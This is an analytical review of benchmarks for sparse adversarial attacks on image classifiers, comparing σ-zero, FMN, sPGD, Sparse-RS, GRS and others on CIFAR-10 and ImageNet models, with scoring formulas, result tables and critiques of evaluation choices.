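The ICLR version added two CIFAR-10 models trained on sparse perturbations, and σ-zero did badly on both. With its default settings, it changed a median of 144 features on one and 187 on the other, while FMN changed 32 and 26. At a budget of 24 features, σ-zero succeeded on 12.4% and 18.5% of images, compared with 28.1% and 51.6% for Sparse-RS.

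The researchers then raised the smoothing constant σ from 0.001 to 1 and lowered the starting threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. The medians fell to 27 and 22, and success at 24 features rose to 44.8% and 54.6%, ahead of both other attacks. However, they retuned only σ-zero for these models, so the comparison no longer uses default settings for every attack.

The paper describes σ-zero as needing no time-consuming tuning, which is fair except for models trained on sparse perturbations. A tester who ran only the default version on one of those would greatly overestimate its robustness. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity attacks, by contrast, 42 combinations of the same two settings all gave a median of 12 to 14 features.

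### How AttackBench scores an attack

At the AAAI conference in 2025, Cinà and colleagues presented results for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They tested the attacks on nine models, with one standard and four defended models for CIFAR-10 and one standard and three robust models for ImageNet. The benchmark used the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. Its project page gives a total of 815 comparisons, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 650.

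The optimality score compares whole curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found, and these minimums form the best-known curve. Let ε₀ be the size at which this curve reaches zero, and ρ the model's clean accuracy. If A is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the best-known curve, the score is

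(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best-known result on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing below ε₀ scores zero.

Take three images that a model classifies correctly, so ρ = 1. The table gives the number of features changed.

| Image | Best known | Attack X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | Fails |

Here ε₀ = 10. The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, with failures and sizes above 10 counted as 10. This area is (2 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6 for attack X and (2 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5.33 for the best-known curve. The score is (10 − 6)/(10 − 5.33), or about 86%.

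Attack X loses points only on the second image. Its failure on the third does not affect the score, because even the best-known result there equals ε₀. The hardest image can still affect the score by raising ε₀. If its best-known perturbation were 100 features instead of 10, attack X would score 99% with the same results. An attack can therefore score highly on a model with a few very resistant images despite large relative differences on the ordinary ones.

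Images that the model already misclassifies cancel out of the score, which is an advantage over the success rates in the σ-zero study. The score also covers every budget at once, but it depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. If a new attack got the second image misclassified by changing one feature, attack X's score would fall from 86% to 71%.

### Rankings for the l0 norm

The overall score is the average over models. In the table, the CIFAR-10 times are those for the slowest model.

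| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 seconds | ImageNet score | ImageNet seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 292 | 99.8% | 345 |
| FMN | 85.3% | 279 | 87.5% | 359 |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 106 | 71.2% | 76 |
| PGD₀ | 66.7% | 545 | 39.2% | 1,680 |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 280 | 53.6% | 345 |

These times appear to be for a whole batch, which contained 128 images on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. In a separate test with one image per batch, attacks that used about 2,000 passes took around ten seconds.

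The first-place attacks match those in the σ-zero study. Both studies tested the standard WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, and on that model σ-zero, FMN, VFGA and PDPGD rank in the same order by median and by optimality score.

VFGA's third place on ImageNet is doubtful. In the extended version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues print a score beside each attack's curve, and VFGA's four ImageNet scores average only 46.9%, which would put it behind PDPGD. The scores in the main table may be too high for attacks that fail on some images. For example, one library's version of the attack FAB succeeded on 5% of images for the standard CIFAR-10 model, which is the share the model misclassifies without any attack. By the formula, its score should be about zero, but the tables list 61% for the l1 norm. σ-zero's scores don't have this problem because it succeeded on every image.

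The limit on passes also hurts VFGA. It uses about 22 passes for each feature it changes, so 2,000 passes allow only about 90 changed features. In AttackBench, it succeeded on 63.6% of ImageNet images. In the σ-zero study, which limited iterations instead of passes, it succeeded on at least 95.5% of images for each of the six ImageNet models it was run on. A greedy attack that tests many candidates needs a larger limit for images that require hundreds of changes. The limit also puts PGD₀ at a disadvantage, because it must divide its passes among several budgets.

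### Rankings for the l1 norm

The attacks rank differently when the benchmark measures the sum of the changes. The table lists the attacks that reached the top five on at least one dataset. A dash means the paper gives no average score.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 seconds | ImageNet score | ImageNet seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2% | 280 | 97.3% | 339 |
| APGD-L1 | 90.9% | 892 | 98.0% | 1,086 |
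| FMN | 90.4% | 276 | – | – |
| APGD_t | 85.4% | 861 | 94.8% | 990 |
| EAD | 72% | 97 | 90.7% | 78 |
| ALMA | 70% | 277 | 92.5% | 359 |

PDPGD ranks last for the l0 norm on CIFAR-10 and first for the l1 norm. The two versions use different penalties, and the l1 penalty evidently works much better. On ImageNet, APGD-L1 beat the l1 version by less than a percentage point but took three times as long.

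The paper's table gives EAD a score of 70% and a time of 277 seconds on CIFAR-10, but those figures match ALMA's results in the detailed tables. ALMA is an attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs. Its average score hides a large difference between models, as it scored 97% on the standard CIFAR-10 model and 17% on a model whose defence makes gradients unreliable.

### Several versions of the same attack

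Some implementations of the same attack are far weaker than others. For the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD's original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 25.6%, because ART's version uses extra restarts. EAD scored 72% in the Foolbox library and 53% in ART. On the model with unreliable gradients, Foolbox's EAD succeeded on every image and ART's on 47%. ART's EAD ran about five backward passes for every forward pass, so it reached its limit after fewer iterations.

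A default setting can change an attack's score just as a programming error can. For dense l2 attacks on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two use different loss functions by default. The three versions of FMN, by contrast, had nearly identical l1 scores.

For the l0 norm, only FMN had two working implementations, which differed by about one percentage point on average. A third FMN implementation, in Foolbox, crashed. The original Brendel–Bethge code also crashed whenever some images in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point.

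Nearly all the top-ranked attacks in the benchmark rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and many also shrink the steps during the run. An experiment in the σ-zero paper supports the importance of rescaling. Removing it raised σ-zero's median perturbation size on one CIFAR-10 model from 32 to 65 features.

### How far the rankings can be trusted

Default settings make the comparison reproducible, but they can disadvantage older attacks. The clearest case is SparseFool, which in the σ-zero study changed a median of 3,072 features on CIFAR-10, every feature in the image. Césaire and colleagues had measured a median of 9 on a different CIFAR-10 network, with 99.3% success. A gap that large suggests a fault in the later run or its settings, so the σ-zero result is weak evidence of how good SparseFool is. The ranking metric disadvantages EAD, which minimises the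 l1 and l2 norms but is ranked by l0.

The best-known curve in AttackBench is also a weaker standard for the l0 norm than the total of 102 implementations suggests, because only six of them, representing five attacks, produced l0 results. σ-zero's 98.4% therefore means that it nearly always matched the best of those five attacks, including σ-zero itself. The true minimum could be lower. The l0 results don't include Brendel–Bethge, which was σ-zero's closest competitor in the σ-zero study.

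The two studies are not independent, because Cinà, Pintor and Biggio co-wrote both. Pintor and Biggio also helped to develop FMN, while Rony and Ben Ayed, who also co-wrote AttackBench, developed ALMA and the AdvLib library. As in other comparisons by an attack's developers, the researchers may have got better results from their own attacks than from the others. The code for both studies is public, so the developers of a competing attack can test whether better settings would change the ranking.

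Neither study tested GreedyFool, CornerSearch or GreedyPixel. AttackBench lists JSMA but gives no l0 results for it. It covers only gradient-based methods, so it excludes Sparse-RS. σ-zero's large lead over VFGA is therefore weak evidence about greedy attacks in general. In the ImageNet tests by Césaire and colleagues, GreedyFool changed less than half as many features on average as VFGA, so a stronger greedy attack was already available.

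## Fixed-budget tests on standard and robust models

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) built sparse-AutoAttack in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* to test models at a fixed pixel budget. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared GRS against it. These tests measure the budget in pixels rather than features, and they include Sparse-RS, which AttackBench left out. Unless stated otherwise, the scores are robust accuracy, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

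### How sparse-AutoAttack works

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of sPGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, and later attacks skip it, so the order affects the running time but not the score.

The ensemble is at least as strong as its best member, and stronger when the members fail on different images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against l-infinity attacks, with a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-RS failed on 8.5% of the test images, projected sPGD on 9.1%, and the full ensemble on 6.7%.

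Zhong and colleagues left out several techniques that help dense attacks. Momentum and adaptive step sizes did not improve sPGD. Targeted runs against several wrong classes were also weaker than one long untargeted run with the same total number of backward passes.

### Models trained on sparse attacks

sPGD makes progress within a few iterations, so it is fast enough to use in adversarial training. The sAT model learns directly from images that sPGD has attacked. The sTRADES model uses the TRADES loss, which rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises predictions that change under attack. For both models, each training step runs 20 iterations of sPGD and picks the projected or unprojected gradient at random for each batch.

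The training attack may change 120 pixels, six times the test budget. sTRADES trained this way kept a robust accuracy of 61.7% at 20 pixels, compared with 34.0% when the training budget was also 20. Choosing randomly between the projected and unprojected gradients during training mattered about as much. Robust accuracy was 41.5% with only the projected gradient and 39.4% with only the unprojected one.

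The table gives Zhong and Liu's results for CIFAR-10 models at 20 pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD₀ | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against l1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| On PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

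The model trained on PGD₀ looks fairly robust against PGD₀, but the ensemble breaks almost every image. On sAT and sTRADES, Sparse-RS accounts for nearly all of the ensemble's strength. CornerSearch, which also works without gradients, left 52.1% of a 1,000-image sample unbroken on sAT and 69.9% on sTRADES. It did better than every gradient attack in the test but took about ten hours per 1,000 images.

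Zhong and Liu call this failure of the gradient attacks "gradient masking". Soft labels and random noise, which narrowed the gap between sPGD and Sparse-RS in one-step training, also narrow it in 20-step training. When Zhong and colleagues added both to sTRADES in their 2025 follow-up, the gap shrank from 20 points to 6, but clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.2%. On sAT, soft labels alone cut the gap from 39 points to 18.

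### sPGD and Sparse-RS as iterations grow

sPGD is much stronger than Sparse-RS below about 1,000 iterations, both on standard models and on models trained against dense or l1 attacks. Sparse-RS does so badly below 100 iterations that training with 20 iterations of it gave trivial results. It catches up with more iterations and was still improving at 10,000, when Zhong and Liu stopped their tests.

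Zhong and colleagues also measured the average number of iterations before an attack succeeded on four CIFAR-10 models. The table adds the equivalent in forward-pass units, counting 3 per sPGD iteration and 1 per Sparse-RS iteration.

| Model trained | Iterations, sPGD / Sparse-RS | Units, sPGD / Sparse-RS | Success rate, sPGD / Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity attacks | 274 / 691 | 822 / 691 | 90.9% / 91.5% |
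| Against l2 attacks | 101 / 916 | 303 / 916 | 94.2% / 89.5% |
| Against l1 attacks | 380 / 1,157 | 1,140 / 1,157 | 81.2% / 75.0% |
| With sTRADES | 568 / 1,643 | 1,704 / 1,643 | 18.3% / 38.2% |

sPGD needs fewer iterations on every model, but in forward-pass units it has a clear advantage only on the l2-robust one. The averages also cover successes only, which makes an attack look slower if it eventually breaks harder images. This matters most on sTRADES. The success rates there include the 10.2% of images that the model misclassifies anyway, so sPGD actually broke about 8% of the test images and Sparse-RS broke 28%.

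Larger images favour sPGD. In tests on 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attacks could change up to 200 pixels. On a model trained against l1 attacks, projected sPGD left 18.6% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 50.2%. Sparse-RS was stronger on an sAT model, however, leaving 61.4% compared with 77.8% for the better version of sPGD.

### The November 2026 comparison

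*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models, giving every attack in the main comparison 10,000 iterations or queries. The researchers attacked the standard CIFAR-10 model with budgets of 5 and 10 pixels and the other eleven with a budget of 20, for a total of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. The main ImageNet budget was 50 pixels. They used 1,000 or 2,000 images per CIFAR-10 model and 1,000 per ImageNet model, all separate from the images used for tuning.

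| Model | Pixels | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 10.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES ResNet-18 | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
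| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The robust ResNet-18 models in the second and third rows come from the same research group but were trained against different norms. Zhong and Liu had tested both models on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and each score in the table for Sparse-RS and the two versions of sPGD is within a percentage point of their result.

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in 8 of the 18 main settings, not significantly different in 9 and significantly weaker in 1. With a Bonferroni correction for the 18 tests (p < 0.05/18), six of the eight wins and the one loss would remain significant. Across all CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed.

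The evidence is weaker on ImageNet. Over the four robust models, GRS broke 90 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 60 that GRS missed. The XCiT transformer accounts for 50 of the 90 and 30 of the 60. On the other three models, all convolutional networks, the counts are 40 and 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GRS was at least as strong as Sparse-RS in every main setting, but it used three times as many forward-pass units. The paper does not include a 30,000-query run of Sparse-RS, which would match GRS's compute. Because Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries in Zhong and Liu's tests, a longer run might close some of the smaller gaps, such as the 3.4 points on sTRADES.

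### Where the order of sPGD and Sparse-RS reverses

On CIFAR-10, the training method largely determines which attack is stronger. Sparse-RS beats the better of the two sPGD runs on the standard model, on all four l-infinity-robust convolutional networks, and on sAT and sTRADES. The better sPGD run wins on all four l2-robust networks. It also wins on an l-infinity-robust XCiT, with 9.7% against 16.3% for Sparse-RS, so the architecture matters too.

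sPGD won on the models where the gradient more accurately ranked the pixels that the attack could remove. The rank correlation was at least 0.36 on those five models and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. This pattern did not hold on ImageNet, where the correlation was above 0.4 on all five models but Sparse-RS still won on two of them at 50 pixels.

Whether sPGD or Sparse-RS does better on ImageNet depends on the budget. Each cell in the next table gives the result of the better sPGD run, followed by the Sparse-RS result. The first model is standard and the other four are l-infinity-robust, named after their lead developers where needed.

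| ImageNet model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 23.9% / 20.0% | 3.7% / 5.3% | 0.3% / 1.7% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 14.4% / 12.7% | 5.3% / 6.5% | 1.3% / 4.1% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 27.2% / 19.8% | 10.5% / 9.5% | 4.5% / 5.7% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 21.4% / 17.9% | 10.6% / 9.3% | 4.8% / 6.8% |
| XCiT transformer | 48.0% / 51.2% | 30.5% / 40.3% | 15.8% / 34.0% |

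At 20 pixels, Sparse-RS is stronger than sPGD on all four convolutional networks, but at 100 pixels sPGD is stronger on all four. Some of the differences are only one or two points on 1,000 images, and the paper gives no paired tests of the two attacks, but the shift is in the same direction on every model.

Zhong and Liu had reached a similar conclusion from tests with up to 50 pixels on CIFAR-10. They write that Sparse-RS is slightly better only on the l-infinity-robust model at small budgets, and that sPGD is better on every model as the budget grows. Their own results for sTRADES at 20 pixels contradict this, as does the 2026 test of sAT. On sAT, Sparse-RS left 73.0% of images unbroken at 5 pixels and 19.5% at 30 pixels, while the better sPGD run left 80.1% and 72.0%. A larger budget helps the random search far more than sPGD when the gradient points to the wrong pixels.

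### GreedyPixel, PGD₀ and σ-zero

With the same budgets as in the main comparison, three other attacks did much worse than GRS on CIFAR-10, and two of them also did much worse on ImageNet.

| Model | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 6.0% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-robust ResNet-18 | 5.0% | 23.4% | 21.4% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-robust ResNet-18 | 6.4% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 58.4% |
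| CIFAR-10, sTRADES ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

GreedyPixel's scores partly reflect how the researchers enforced the budget. To keep the attack within k changes, they cut its candidate list to the first k pixels, so a pixel that GreedyPixel tries and rejects still takes up one of the k places. With k = 20, one pass takes only 160 queries, after which the attack can only revisit the same 20 pixels. Letting it continue down the list until it had changed k pixels would also have respected the budget. The test shows that the first k pixels in a fixed gradient ranking are a poor choice, but it is weaker evidence of what GreedyPixel can do with a full budget.

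The result for PGD₀ is more reliable, at least on CIFAR-10. The 2026 comparison split its iterations into runs of 100 steps from many starting points. Zhong and Liu used runs of 300 steps with five restarts and added targeted attacks on nine wrong classes. On the l-infinity-robust ResNet-18, both tests left 21.4% of images unbroken, so the weakness doesn't come from one choice of restarts, although both tests used the same step size.

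σ-zero has a split result. It is far behind on CIFAR-10, but on the Salman and Wong ResNet-50 models there is no significant difference between it and GRS. GRS was significantly stronger on the other three ImageNet models, by 1.5 to 10.8 points, with the largest gap on XCiT.

σ-zero is at a disadvantage here mainly because it minimises the number of changed features, while this test counts pixels, and its earlier results suggest that the disadvantage is large. In its own benchmark, σ-zero left 23.5% of images unbroken on an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24 features, and 4.6% with 50. Its scores at 20 pixels on the l-infinity-robust convolutional networks here range from 18.8% to 23.4%, close to the 24-feature result. σ-zero therefore seems to do little better with 20 pixels than it would with about 20 features. On ImageNet, most images need so few changed features that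 the perturbation fits within 50 pixels even if each feature lies in a different pixel.

σ-zero has a second problem on sAT and sTRADES. The researchers ran it with its default settings, which its own benchmark had already found to fail on models trained on sparse attacks. Its scores of 78.4% and 85.8% on these two models are fair evidence that the defaults are weak there, but a poor estimate of what a tuned σ-zero could achieve.

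### Running time and equal compute

For an image that resists every attack, the ensemble takes 7 forward-pass units per iteration and GRS takes 3. On an NVIDIA L40, GRS took 138–166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three models, about as long as a single sPGD run. The three ensemble members took 527–699 seconds when each ran on every image.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* timed only the projected version of sPGD and assumed that the unprojected version takes equally long. Zhong and Liu's timings support this. The two versions took 42 and 45 minutes per 1,000 images on sTRADES with an older V100 processor.

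In the same timings, skipping broken images doesn't always save time. The three attacks took 146 minutes in total when run separately, including 59 for Sparse-RS, and the cascade took 148. On sTRADES, the two sPGD runs leave more than 80% of the images unbroken, and Sparse-RS still has to attack those. The cascade should save more time on models where the first attack breaks most images, but neither paper reports timings for such a model.

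To compare the attacks at similar compute, the researchers gave an earlier version of GRS either two runs of 10,000 steps or one run of 23,000 steps. The two versions of GRS are equally strong on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 model | Ensemble, 7 units | GRS, 3 units | Earlier GRS, two runs, 6 units | Earlier GRS, one long run, 6.9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 pixels | 5.7% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
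| l-infinity-robust | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| l2-robust | 4.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 55.3% |

The long run was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of the 13 configurations, level on 4 and weaker on 1. Two short runs broke more images than the ensemble on 11 configurations, the same number on 1 and fewer on 1. The paper reports no significance tests for the short runs. There is no equal-compute comparison on ImageNet.

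### Where the ensemble is still stronger

The l2-robust ResNet-18 is the one main setting where the ensemble clearly beats GRS. The ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. The long run reduced the gap but did not close it. GRS could not replace even one member of the ensemble here, unprojected sPGD, which alone scored 5.8%, slightly better than the 6.4% for GRS.

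The ensemble also beat GRS on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, leaving 0.3% of images unbroken compared with 0.9%. The difference was only six images, but GRS broke none that the ensemble missed. At 50 pixels on the same model, the ensemble was significantly stronger than one of three GRS runs with different random seeds. Projected sPGD is especially strong on this network and matched the ensemble by itself at 100 pixels.

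GRS and the ensemble often fail on different images, so a tester with enough compute can run both. On sAT, the combination left 31.9% of images unbroken, compared with 35.2% for the ensemble and 34.8% for GRS. On the ImageNet XCiT with 50 pixels, it left 23.4%, compared with 28.4% for the ensemble and 26.4% for GRS. Even on the l2-robust ResNet-18, adding GRS to the ensemble lowered the share of unbroken images from 4.7% to 3.9%.
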